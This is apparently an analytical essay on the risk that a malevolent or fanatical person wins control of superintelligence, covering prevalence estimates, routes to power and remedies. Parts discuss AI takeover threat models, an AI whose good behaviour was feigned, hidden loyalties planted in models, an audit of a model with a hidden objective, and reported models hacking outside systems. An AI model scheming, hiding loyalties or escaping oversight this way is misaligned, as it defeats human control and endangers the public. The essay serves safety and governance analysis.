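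More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a 16-question survey on the general tendency that seems to underlie the dark traits. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Some people were probably joking or thinking of someone who had hurt them badly, so these answers don't show that a sixth of humanity is sadistic. Consistently dark answers are much rarer. On a website where anyone can take the test, only about 3 per cent of people average 4 or more out of 5.

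All of this relies heavily on people describing themselves honestly, so it is poor at identifying liars. Someone who wants to run a government or an AI company has good reason to give the nicer answer. Some people also deceive themselves. *What is malevolence?* describes narcissists who sincerely believe that only they can save the world and that they are entitled to crush anyone who disagrees. Some of its authors became interested in the subject after dealing with highly narcissistic and manipulative people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible. So a developer's sincere concern for humanity isn't strong evidence that the developer can be trusted with power.

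### Are leaders worse than other people?

Althaus and Baumann say only that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. Their caution seems right. In the combined psychopathy data, the rate was 12.9 per cent in samples of managers, executives and other professionals, almost three times the overall figure, but only a few studies looked at such groups and their results vary widely. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions claims of 6, 12 and 21 per cent for various groups.

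The evidence on politicians is thinner. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. That is a large difference, but the candidates answered only six questions, and students aren't typical of the public. Experts also tend to rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the average person, though they probably already had opinions about the presidents they rated.

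Dark traits could help people get promoted without making them good at their jobs. According to *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, overall job performance declines as psychopathy increases, although communication and creativity improve. Narcissists often make an excellent first impression, then lose support as people get to know them. A study that followed 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely to end up in prison or homeless than in corporate leadership.

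Dark traits are probably somewhat more common among leaders than in the general population, but nobody has measured this well, least of all for the people who matter here. The 15 psychopathy studies come from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Sweden, Portugal and Belgium, so none covers China or any other autocracy that might overtake the democracies. *What is malevolence?* suggests that some political systems may select so strongly for ruthlessness that the rate in the population hardly matters. To become the leader of North Korea, for example, someone would have to survive in a ruling circle where kindness could get them killed.

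### Who has power now

The present distribution of power is more encouraging. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that the three clearly fanatical governments (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) rule about 2 per cent of the world's people and have 0.5 per cent of its GDP. Liberal democracies have about 75 per cent of GDP. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. But almost six billion people, most of humanity, live in countries without free and fair elections and so already have little say over who rules them.

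GDP is a reasonable guide to which countries can afford the AI race. North Korea's GDP is about $30 billion, and it spends perhaps a quarter of that, or about $7.5 billion a year, on its armed forces and nuclear programme. Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in a single share sale in November 2026.

It is a much worse guide to who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives. In May 1928 the Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote in Germany, then one of the world's most scientifically advanced countries, and less than five years later Hitler was chancellor. The figures also classify governments by ideology, so a malevolent president of a rich democracy would count towards the 75 per cent.

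### Four routes for a malevolent actor

A fanatical government could try to win the race outright, but Althaus and his colleagues think it "looks next to impossible" for the most fanatical regimes to catch up. These regimes also tend to reject useful evidence, drive away scientists and quarrel with potential allies. The Nazis' hostility to "Jewish physics" set back their nuclear programme, and many of the scientists they drove out went to work for their enemies. A race makes this route harder for small countries, because the front-runners keep spending more. It could help a large autocracy, which may spend far more on AI if it thinks it is in a race. If China won under its present government, the winner would be an authoritarian state that Althaus and his colleagues consider largely pragmatic, but a worse leader could inherit that state.

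A malevolent actor could avoid most of the cost of developing a leading AI model by stealing one. Fanatical regimes have often taken technology from more open societies, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that autocracies with skilled hackers could steal a model's trained parameters. A race probably makes theft easier because companies in a hurry put off expensive security work, although it could also persuade governments to guard the models better. But theft by itself doesn't put the thief ahead, because the victim still has the model. If the thief has a tenth as many chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies. A regime like North Korea's would therefore be more likely to use a stolen model to make itself impossible to overthrow than to conquer the world.

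A malevolent person could instead rise to power inside a country or company that is already winning. This route seems the most likely, because others have already paid for the chips and done the research. It also has the most precedents. Most fanatical rulers came to power through a coup or revolution in an existing state, as Lenin and Mao did. Hitler failed at a coup in 1923 and then took over from within. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar route, in which someone seizes the leading AI country first and expands from there.

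AI might change which kind of person succeeds in seizing power. Fanatics have usually had an advantage in violent struggles because their followers would die for them. If AI replaced most of those followers, their devotion would matter less, and a selfish schemer would have a better chance than in the past. AI could also make a nearly bloodless coup possible, which might tempt people who would never order a massacre. For this reason, Althaus and his colleagues think malevolent people and fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They worry more about how much worse the result would be if such people took power.

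A race adds most to the risk from this route. It gives leaders reasons to keep AI projects secret and to merge them, which leaves fewer people able to stop a usurper. It could also affect who is chosen to lead. *What is malevolence?* cites research suggesting that narcissism helps politicians most in turbulent or highly competitive times. A board or electorate that believes it has six months to beat China may well prefer a ruthless leader.

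Open-weight models are the easiest to get but the least useful for ruling the world, because a would-be ruler's opponents can run them too. They could still help a terrorist plan an attack, or help a small country's dictator monitor his citizens without renting AI from a foreign company that might switch it off. The early stages of a race probably encourage open-weight releases, because developers that are behind can win users by giving their models away. Near the end of the race, governments would have strong reasons to forbid these releases.

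### From 23 per cent to a rough figure

The chance of a malevolent winner is the chance that a few people take control, multiplied by the chance that those people are malevolent. If the chance that they are malevolent is 5 per cent, the chance of a malevolent winner is about 1 per cent. At 20 per cent it is about 5 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is about 12 per cent. The values of 5, 20 and 50 per cent are only illustrations, but we can say what would have to be true for each.

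Suppose that 5 per cent of the people who might seize control are malevolent, which is close to the rate of psychopathy in the population. If they are *k* times as likely to succeed as anyone else, their share of the winners is 0.05*k* / (0.05*k* + 0.95). This gives:

| How much likelier malevolent people are to succeed (*k*) | Malevolent share of winners | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 5% | 1% |
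| About 5 times | 20% | 5% |
| 19 times | 50% | 12% |

The first row assumes the winner is chosen at random. That is probably too optimistic, because most people don't want to rule the world. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that the future could depend on "those who happened to have dictatorial aspirations". A 19-fold advantage seems too high if malevolent people are only somewhat more likely to attempt a coup, though they might also be better at carrying one out. But if 13 per cent of the contenders are malevolent, as the studies of managers and professionals might suggest, about a 7-fold advantage is enough to bring the chance of a malevolent winner to 50 per cent. Something like the middle row seems the most reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out either of the others.

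The calculation assumes that the winners all have the same character, which is unlikely in a group. If each of 24 people has a 4.5 per cent chance of being a psychopath, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them is. The others might outvote him at first, but perhaps not for long. Of the seven full members of the Soviet Politburo in the summer of 1924, only Stalin was still alive at the end of 1940.

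nonplus's figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment succeeds, so a real-world estimate has to include the chance of each. If superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of arriving, and alignment then has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, every figure is multiplied by 0.35, and the middle row falls from about 5 per cent to 1.6 per cent. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out fanatics without dark traits, rulers who become cruel later, and tyrants who control only part of the world. Even a 1 per cent chance would be high for an outcome so terrible and irreversible.

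The first factor, the 23 per cent, should rise if one developer pulls far ahead, if a government merges the leading companies into a single project, or if China takes the lead. It should fall if several developers stay level, or if legislatures and courts find out what the strongest models can do and who controls them. The second factor depends more on how the winner gains control. An elected president who slowly accumulates power by legal means might be vain or mistaken without being malevolent, whereas a plot that requires killing colleagues would put off nearly everyone who isn't malevolent. It also depends on how well boards, parties and voters can recognise dangerous people, the worst of whom are good at hiding their character.

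The two factors also affect each other. If ruthless people are more likely to try to seize power, keeping them out of high office would make takeovers by small groups both less likely and less cruel. Suppose malevolent winners account for 5 points of the 23 per cent. Keeping all such people away from power might reduce the total to about 18 per cent, although others would probably seize some of the opportunities they left.

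These figures are judgements, because nobody has ever controlled a superintelligence and so there are no past cases to count. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about regular events such as elections, but someone would win this race at most once. More research could narrow the range somewhat, for example by finding out how often people with dark traits rise to the top of governments and technology companies. At present, two well-informed people could agree on every published study and still disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of a malevolent winner.

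## What most people want and what a malevolent winner would destroy

How much harm a malevolent winner would do depends partly on how far his aims differ from everyone else's. If most people wanted to see their enemies tortured, letting a sadist control a superintelligence might not be much worse than deciding its use by majority vote. So it matters whether most people are broadly reasonable.

### A survey about hell

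For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme punishment. People rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale:

1. "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", so that all evil people suffer extremely for ever.
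2. If they could, they would create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
3. The world should have a system like that.

Two more questions checked whether people meant it. The first was how long "the most evil or extremely immoral people" should feel extreme, unbearable pain, with answers from "Not at all" to "Forever". The second was "Of all the people in the world, what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever?" The researchers counted people as consistent if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever", and gave a proportion of at least 1 per cent. One per cent of humanity is about 82 million people, so someone who wanted this only for Hitler and a few others wouldn't count as consistent.

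| Consistently agreed that | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| we should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| they would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| the world should have one | 8–11% | 19–24% |

These percentages come from only 1,084 people, about a third of those who took part. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks or didn't say they had answered completely honestly. They also dropped people who contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80 per cent of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60 per cent deserved unbearable pain. A stricter selection of 748 people gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

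The 1,084 people were spread over six countries, an average of about 180 per country, which gives a margin of error of five or six points even if the samples were random. In Pakistan only 13 per cent of people passed the checks. If the researchers surveyed equal numbers in each country, about 67 Pakistanis remained, and the 10.5 per cent of them who consistently wanted to create hell were seven people.

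The differences between countries are even less reliable. In British and American samples from one survey website, 18 to 20 per cent agreed with the hell statement, compared with 51 to 57 per cent in Chinese, Pakistani, Saudi and Turkish samples from another. But the two websites attract different people. Among American respondents, 39 per cent on the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent on the second, which is closer to the national figure. Translation may also have changed what the questions meant.

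A deeper problem is that people can endorse something in a survey without wanting it to happen. Althaus and his colleagues suspect that many people hurrying through the survey read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens one of his books with a detailed fantasy about torturing Hitler, but insists that he would never want to act on it. Most people who endorse hell in a survey would probably be horrified if somebody started to create it.

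The researchers reply that a powerful AI could make acting on a wish as easy as answering a survey, because it would ask what you want and then do it. They point out that the crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably could not have killed its people by hand. This is a good reason to worry about giving anyone that much power based on their stated opinions, but it doesn't show that a fifth of any country would say yes if the AI explained the consequences.

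In every country, at least three-quarters of the people who passed the checks did not consistently support eternal torture, even for the worst people alive. But a sizeable minority did, and they weren't all sadists, since wanting to create hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25). It correlated similarly or slightly more strongly with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). The raw answers are more troubling, because slight majorities in four countries agreed with the hell statement, though many of these people gave inconsistent answers to the other questions.

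A reasonable majority also has to accept neighbours with different values. In the World Values Survey, more than 90 per cent of Pakistanis and more than half of Iranians said that their religion was the only acceptable one. Many of them no doubt live peacefully beside people of other faiths, because disapproving of a religion is different from wanting to suppress it. But extrapolating from another survey suggests that around 350 million Muslims would say that people who leave Islam should die. The reasonable majority probably exists worldwide, but it is less secure in some places than in others, and some of its members would not accept different values on one particular subject.

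### What people want from AI

Americans mostly want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults held that view in late September, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was too slow. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

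Their answers change when slowing down might mean losing. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. In the same poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many people therefore accept the argument for racing even though they fear what it might produce.

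According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

Americans also distrust the people most likely to win. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The survey Labow describes found that 39 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI well, and only 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. An American president or chief executive who gained control of a superintelligence would therefore have a weak claim to be doing what the public wants.

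But Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, and Europeans and North Americans more nervous. Across all the countries, excitement and nervousness are almost equally common, and people often feel both. A worldwide vote on the speed of AI might give a different result from an American one. Opinions about speed also don't show who people think should control a superintelligence, a question most have had little reason to consider.

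### Why nobody can simply look up the majority's values

Even if everyone in the world answered the same questions honestly, the answers would not add up to one set of values. Suppose 100 people choose between racing to build superintelligence, slowing down and pausing:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Race | Slow down | Pause |
| 35 | Pause | Slow down | Race |
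| 25 | Slow down | Pause | Race |

If the option with the most first choices wins, they race. If they drop slowing down, which has the fewest first choices, and hold a run-off between the other two, pausing beats racing by 60 to 40. If they compare the options two at a time, slowing down wins, because it beats racing by 60 to 40 and pausing by 65 to 35. Their preferences are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on who picked the voting method.

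Counting how strongly people feel would give fanatics the most influence, because they feel more strongly than anyone, or can say that they do. The method might seem fairer because it stops a mild preference for one policy from outweighing somebody else's desperate need for another.

Majorities have also been wrong. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup pollsters that they approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94 per cent did. A superintelligence that had permanently enforced the majority's values in 1958 would have preserved a prejudice that few Americans now defend. Most people today pay for factory farming, which kills hundreds of billions of animals a year and which Althaus and his colleagues think may be the greatest moral catastrophe of our time.

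It is easier to say what the majority would refuse. In the example above, 12 people who wanted eternal torture for their enemies would lose under all three voting methods if the other 88 put it last. But a vote won't always prevent such an outcome, given how many people in four countries agreed with the hell statement on its own. The reasonable majority's values are therefore better understood as a few limits on what anyone may do to anyone else, with everything else left open to revision.

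### Deciding together

Several proposals try to settle those questions without making one group's present opinions permanent. The oldest is Yudkowsky's, which originally called for an AI to do what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought harder. The AI would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. For example, a devout villager and an atheist engineer might both want it to end malaria, but neither would want it to settle whether God exists.

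This works only if people's wishes converge as they learn more. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that everyone's wishes would converge and gives Stalin as an example. It also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects some people to want an AI that promotes their religion and never questions it. If the AI acted only where everyone agreed, one sadist could veto a ban on torture, while acting where most people agreed would require somebody to choose a voting method.

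Another proposal is a long reflection, in which humanity puts off irreversible decisions, perhaps for a very long time, while it works out what to do with its new powers. The obvious starting point is to give everyone alive an equal say. People with different views are more likely to notice each other's mistakes and may find principles that most of them can accept.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this reasoning may not extend to fanatics, who are already certain of their answer and want to silence anybody who disagrees. But a process that excluded them, 6 to 12 per cent of the world's people, could hardly be called humanity's. Althaus and his colleagues suggest a compromise in which everyone may speak but some outcomes are ruled out from the start. Ruling out torture and extermination seems right, but it is harder to agree on a longer list. Whoever enforces the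 list also needs enough power to stop a fanatical state without becoming a tyrant.

People who never agree could still trade. Suppose one group cares only about happiness and another mainly about wisdom. They could build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, and each group would get most of what it wanted. Selfish people are also fairly easy to bargain with. If the most profitable way of training AI caused the AI to suffer, altruists could pay its owner to use a slightly less profitable method that didn't.

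Trade is much harder with somebody who wants others to suffer. No shared society would satisfy both Nazis and Jews, because the Nazis wanted a world without Jews. Paying a sadist to leave people alone might work once, but it would reward anybody who threatened to hurt others. People might even make themselves want something horrible so they could demand payment not to do it.

Each of these proposals works only if power is divided or the winner is willing to share it. A malevolent winner would have no reason to bargain with people he could already overrule, or to wait for a debate that might go against him. Besides hurting people, he would destroy everyone else's chance to find out they were wrong and do something about it.

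### Comparing the bad outcomes

A malevolent winner is not the only thing that could take this chance away:

| Outcome | What most people would probably get | Could anyone correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent winner | Fear, and deliberate torment at worst | Only if he changed his mind |
| Well-meaning but unaccountable winner | Comfort without a say | Perhaps, if the ruler listened or gave up power |
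| Several powers, some of them fanatical | Lives that vary greatly from country to country | Yes in free countries, hardly at all in fanatical ones |
| Misaligned AI | Death or powerlessness, or decent treatment if its training partly worked | Probably not |

The well-meaning winner is clearly better than the malevolent one, but how much better depends on what that winner does with power. A ruler who ended disease and then organised a long reflection would have done more good than anyone in history, but the same ruler might do great harm by instead making the moral opinions of 2030 permanent.

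A world divided among several powers is hard to judge because how good it is depends on where you live. North Korea's government has directly caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but its people suffer in other ways too: most of the 26 million are extremely poor, nearly half are malnourished, and dissidents end up in prison camps. Other countries know this but don't intervene, because it would be dangerous and many people object to interfering in other countries' affairs. Free countries have even helped terrible regimes against worse or nearer enemies, as Britain and the United States helped Stalin against Hitler.

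A rough calculation can compare the danger from a single tyrant with the danger from fanatics in a divided world. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance, as in the middle row of the earlier estimate, that a malevolent winner rules everyone. Suppose also that there is a 74 per cent chance that several powers share transformative AI, as Metaculus forecasts, and that fanatical governments would then still rule 2 per cent of humanity. The expected share of humanity under a malevolent winner is 5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent under fanatics in a divided world. The two would be equal if the fanatics' share grew to about 7 per cent. In this example, preventing one tyrant from ruling everyone would remove most of the danger, but a good deal would remain.

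The calculation leaves out war between the powers. Fanatics make war more likely because their threats are easier to believe than their promises. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it feared he would ask for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would probably have preferred to avoid. A similar war fought with superintelligent weapons could kill far more people than the fanatics governed.

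### Would an AI be a better tyrant?

In a note for Forethought, Davidson leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Companies train their models to be helpful and considerate, and a model that escaped control might keep some of this. A person who seizes the whole world is unlikely to be typical, because he has to be willing to betray colleagues and break laws. The public leans the same way in one respect. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worry more about AI agents doing so themselves.

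The best reply is that an AI that seizes the world isn't a typical AI either. Its developers tried to make it obedient and failed, so its earlier good behaviour may have been an act. Even a very selfish human ruler would probably like some people and want them around. He could make everyone rich while giving up very little, whereas an AI with strange goals might not value anything human.

Much of the disagreement depends on how one compares extinction with torment. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a comfortable life without power is worth 1, and a future of deliberate torment is worth −*T*. If 20 per cent of human usurpers would torment everyone and the rest would keep people comfortable, a human takeover would be worth 0.8 − 0.2*T*. If an AI that took over had a 20 per cent chance of keeping people comfortable and otherwise killed everyone, an AI takeover would be worth 0.2. The human takeover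 is better only if *T* is below 3, meaning that torment is less than three times as bad as a comfortable life is good.

But the earlier guess of 20 per cent was for how many winners would be malevolent, and most malevolent people would probably rather live in luxury than torture eight billion people. If only one in ten malevolent winners would choose torture, the limit rises to 39. Someone who thinks endless torture is hundreds of times worse than a good life is good would still prefer the AI. Most people have never had to put a number on this comparison, and the survey about hell suggests that some would find the question confusing.

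Davidson's argument is strongest against the assumption that any human winner would be better than any AI.

### Would a malevolent winner be likelier to lock in his aims?

People who worry about malevolent winners often add that such winners would rule for longer. A kind and humble winner would want to leave future generations free to change course, and a careless one might never think about the distant future, whereas a tyrant would plan to keep his values in force for ever. In the fourteenth century BC, the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's many gods with one, and had some of the other gods' names chiselled off monuments. The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich.

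The claim is much more convincing for fanatics than for malevolent people in general. A fanatic wants his doctrine to outlive him and regards doubt as a sin. Someone like Ted Bundy may not care what happens after his death. He would want to secure his own position, which would have the same lasting effect only if technology let him live forever. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* also limits its concern about malevolent people to those who approve of their own cruelty.

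Well-meaning people lock in rules too. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles. Its drafters had just seen what happened when a dictator could rewrite the rules. A kind winner who feared a cruel successor would have the same reason to make some rules permanent, and might be tempted to add many more. Careless developers could also cause a lock-in by accident, because an AI that pursues a goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal.

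History can't settle the matter, because nearly everyone who tried to make their aims permanent failed. Akhenaten's successors brought back the old gods. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after his death, and China began introducing markets within a few years of Mao's. Kind rulers have also wanted their dynasties to last, but people remember the tyrants' attempts better. The reversals in Egypt, the Soviet Union and China depended heavily on heirs who disagreed with the dead ruler.

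Even a moderate difference in motive can matter. Suppose 20 per cent of winners are malevolent, and that 90 per cent of them would lock in their aims, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Malevolent rulers would then account for 31 per cent of the futures that nobody can change, rather than the 20 per cent expected if both groups were equally likely to lock in their aims. The content of the rules matters more than how often each group locks them in. The West German rules protect people from their government and leave nearly everything else to later voters, whereas a fanatic's rules would leave later generations almost nothing to decide.

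## Remedies and where they work against each other

A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could stop anyone from undoing his victory, so remedies have to work before he wins. Many remedies reduce one source of this danger but increase another. Keeping advanced chips out of China, for example, makes a Chinese victory less likely but makes it easier for someone in the United States to get far ahead of everyone else.

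### Chip controls and a frightened rival

Export controls make a decisive lead less likely only for the countries that can't buy the chips. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The controls' effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe how close China would be without them. Chinese developers might have caught up completely, or the Chinese government might have spent less on making chips at home.

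The closest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones, though central planning was partly responsible. Some companies also evaded the embargo. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and Western governments didn't find out for years.

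A longer lead gives careful developers more time, but it also frightens the other side. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that widening the American lead from 6 months to 18 would let developers cut the risk of losing control of their AI from 20 to 10 per cent. If a war would be equally bad, the wider lead is worth having only if it raises the risk of war by less than 10 percentage points. If there is only an even chance that the developers would spend the extra time on safety, the limit falls to 5 points, so a promise to use the lead carefully matters as much as the lead itself.

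In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the United States should work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it gives China no say in how the United States would use a superintelligence.

*AI-enabled coups* suggests sharing such decisions between countries, as the United States and Britain did in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which barred either from using the atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Britain consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945. But Congress, which knew nothing of the agreement, ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. Since even a close ally's veto lasted less than five years, China would want one that is harder to revoke.

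Chips might help, because a government that controls their supply can offer them in return for inspections. Opponents of racing could support export controls on those terms. But the American government would have to be willing to relax the controls once China complied, and many supporters of the controls would see that as giving up the lead.

### Keeping out spies and keeping out the boss

Better security makes it harder for a cruel regime to steal an AI it couldn't have built, but there is no public evidence that any company can keep out a determined state. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model, mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the trained parameters a thief would want). So even a leading company thought its protection wasn't good enough for the model it was about to train.

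The easiest way to protect a model from spies is to give fewer people access to it, but this gives a chief executive or general the exclusive access that a plotter needs. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that also works against the most senior people in a project. They suggest giving different teams control of different stages of development, having several people review all the code, and requiring several people's permission to use a model without its safeguards.

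They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model. A program computes a short code from the model's parameters, and several organisations keep a copy of the code. If anyone changes the parameters later, a newly computed code won't match those copies. This check doesn't detect a hidden loyalty that somebody put into the model during training.

All of these precautions slow the work down. A company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to keep the ones that stop foreign spies and drop the ones that restrain its own managers.

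### Rules for the AI itself

Another approach is to build AI that refuses some of its owner's orders. Developers already write model specs, which describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. Davidson and colleagues want these specs to forbid models from helping with a coup, breaking the law, or putting secret loyalties into later models.

One proposal for military AI is that nobody should command enough autonomous weapons to seize power. Many officers could each control a small group of robots, as in an ordinary army, or a large group of robots could act only after several officials approved, with a possible veto by a court. The proposal also includes off-switches that don't depend on the AI's own judgement. But a plotter who gained control of an off-switch could disable the robots that might have stopped him.

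It is also difficult to specify what an AI should do when people disagree about the law. If it follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, they can make it serve aims they hid from everyone else. If it defers to a committee, the committee itself can stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, it may act on a loophole that nobody anticipated. Davidson and colleagues have no neat solution, but they recommend testing models on a very large number of unusual cases before anyone relies on the models.

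Auditors then have to check that a model follows the rules. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging for audits with full access, but the model was much weaker than a superintelligence, and no chief executive was trying to obstruct the auditors.

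The United States has so far relied on voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

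According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the government announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the race. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

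Outside auditors are needed because companies can ignore their own staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the accord deals mainly with models that misbehave. An AI that faithfully helped a chief executive deceive the board, or a president spy on his opponents, could pass an audit designed to find models that disobey. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which would be a poor check on a president if he could appoint and remove its members.

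A leader strong enough to seize power might also be strong enough to abolish the rules against it. Davidson and colleagues reply that powerful people have a reason to accept the rules now, while none of them knows who the usurper would be. A president has to worry that AI systems are secretly loyal to a company's chief executive, and the chief executive has to worry that the president will use robots to seize power. This reason weakens once one of them becomes confident of winning.

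### Who should have the strongest systems

If several branches of government and several companies have equally good AI, no single leader can easily outwit the rest. But every extra user is also somebody who might misuse it. Davidson and colleagues deal with this by treating different abilities differently:

| What the AI is good at | Who should have access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion and political analysis | The public where possible, otherwise people from all parties, boards, auditors and allied governments | One faction could use exclusive access to outmanoeuvre all the others |
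| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, then a wider group | The same skill can repair a weakness or exploit it |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and auditors | A few executives could otherwise create loyalties that nobody else can detect |
| Weapons development | A few users, under several government bodies | Wide access could arm terrorists, but secrecy could arm a plotter |

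Limited sharing is often the best choice. Suppose one user in a million would try to use a dangerous AI for mass murder. If ten million people had access, about ten would try, but if only 20 institutions had it, it is very unlikely that any of them would. Sharing with those 20 institutions also ends the monopoly, and giving access to ten million more users adds much less protection against a coup.

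Choosing the 20 is the hard part. If a president picks them all, they may all be loyal to him. The 20 should include his opponents in the legislature, and preferably some people outside the country. They also need enough chips, because a legislator who can run only one copy of a model has little chance against an executive branch running a million.

Open-weight release avoids the problem of who decides who gets access, and a government can't switch the model off for a dissident. But the release can't be undone, so a terrorist group keeps its copy even after everybody has learned what the model can do, and it can usually remove the safeguards. The case for open weights is therefore good for most abilities in the first row of the table and poor for those in the last row.

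### One project or several

Spreading access among companies keeps them racing against each other. A government could end that race by merging the companies into one project, which could spend more on safety and guard its models better. Davidson and colleagues accept these advantages but would avoid a merger unless other dangers made it necessary.

Suppose each of three projects has a 20 per cent chance of losing its best model to a foreign spy in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one project loses its model is 49 per cent. A merged project would have a 20 per cent chance with the same security, and perhaps 10 per cent with better security. For someone who worries most about a hostile government, this is a strong argument for merging.

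Having several AI projects makes a hidden loyalty more likely to arise but easier to catch. Suppose each project has a 10 per cent chance of producing AI that secretly serves its leader. With three projects, the chance that at least one does so rises to 27 per cent, but the chance that all three do is only 0.1 per cent, and any honest system can watch the others. A single project would have to audit itself with systems that might share the loyalty, because nobody else would have AI good enough to check it.

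An army that buys robots from three manufacturers also loses this protection if all three used the same company's AI to design the robots. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the manufacturers to rely on different AI projects. Even then, the protection would work only if the loyal robots were allowed to act against the disloyal ones.

A government that merges the projects anyway could still keep some of these checks. Davidson and colleagues would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, in which several organisations would sell access to the systems the project trains. Courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments would oversee the partnership, and no one could make the important decisions alone. Each of these conditions removes some of the speed and secrecy that make a merger attractive during a race, so officials who merge the companies to beat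 China are the least likely to insist on them.

### Slowing down

An agreement to slow down would weaken the race, and with it the pressure to merge, hide and hurry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Speaking to Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler also asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by companies.

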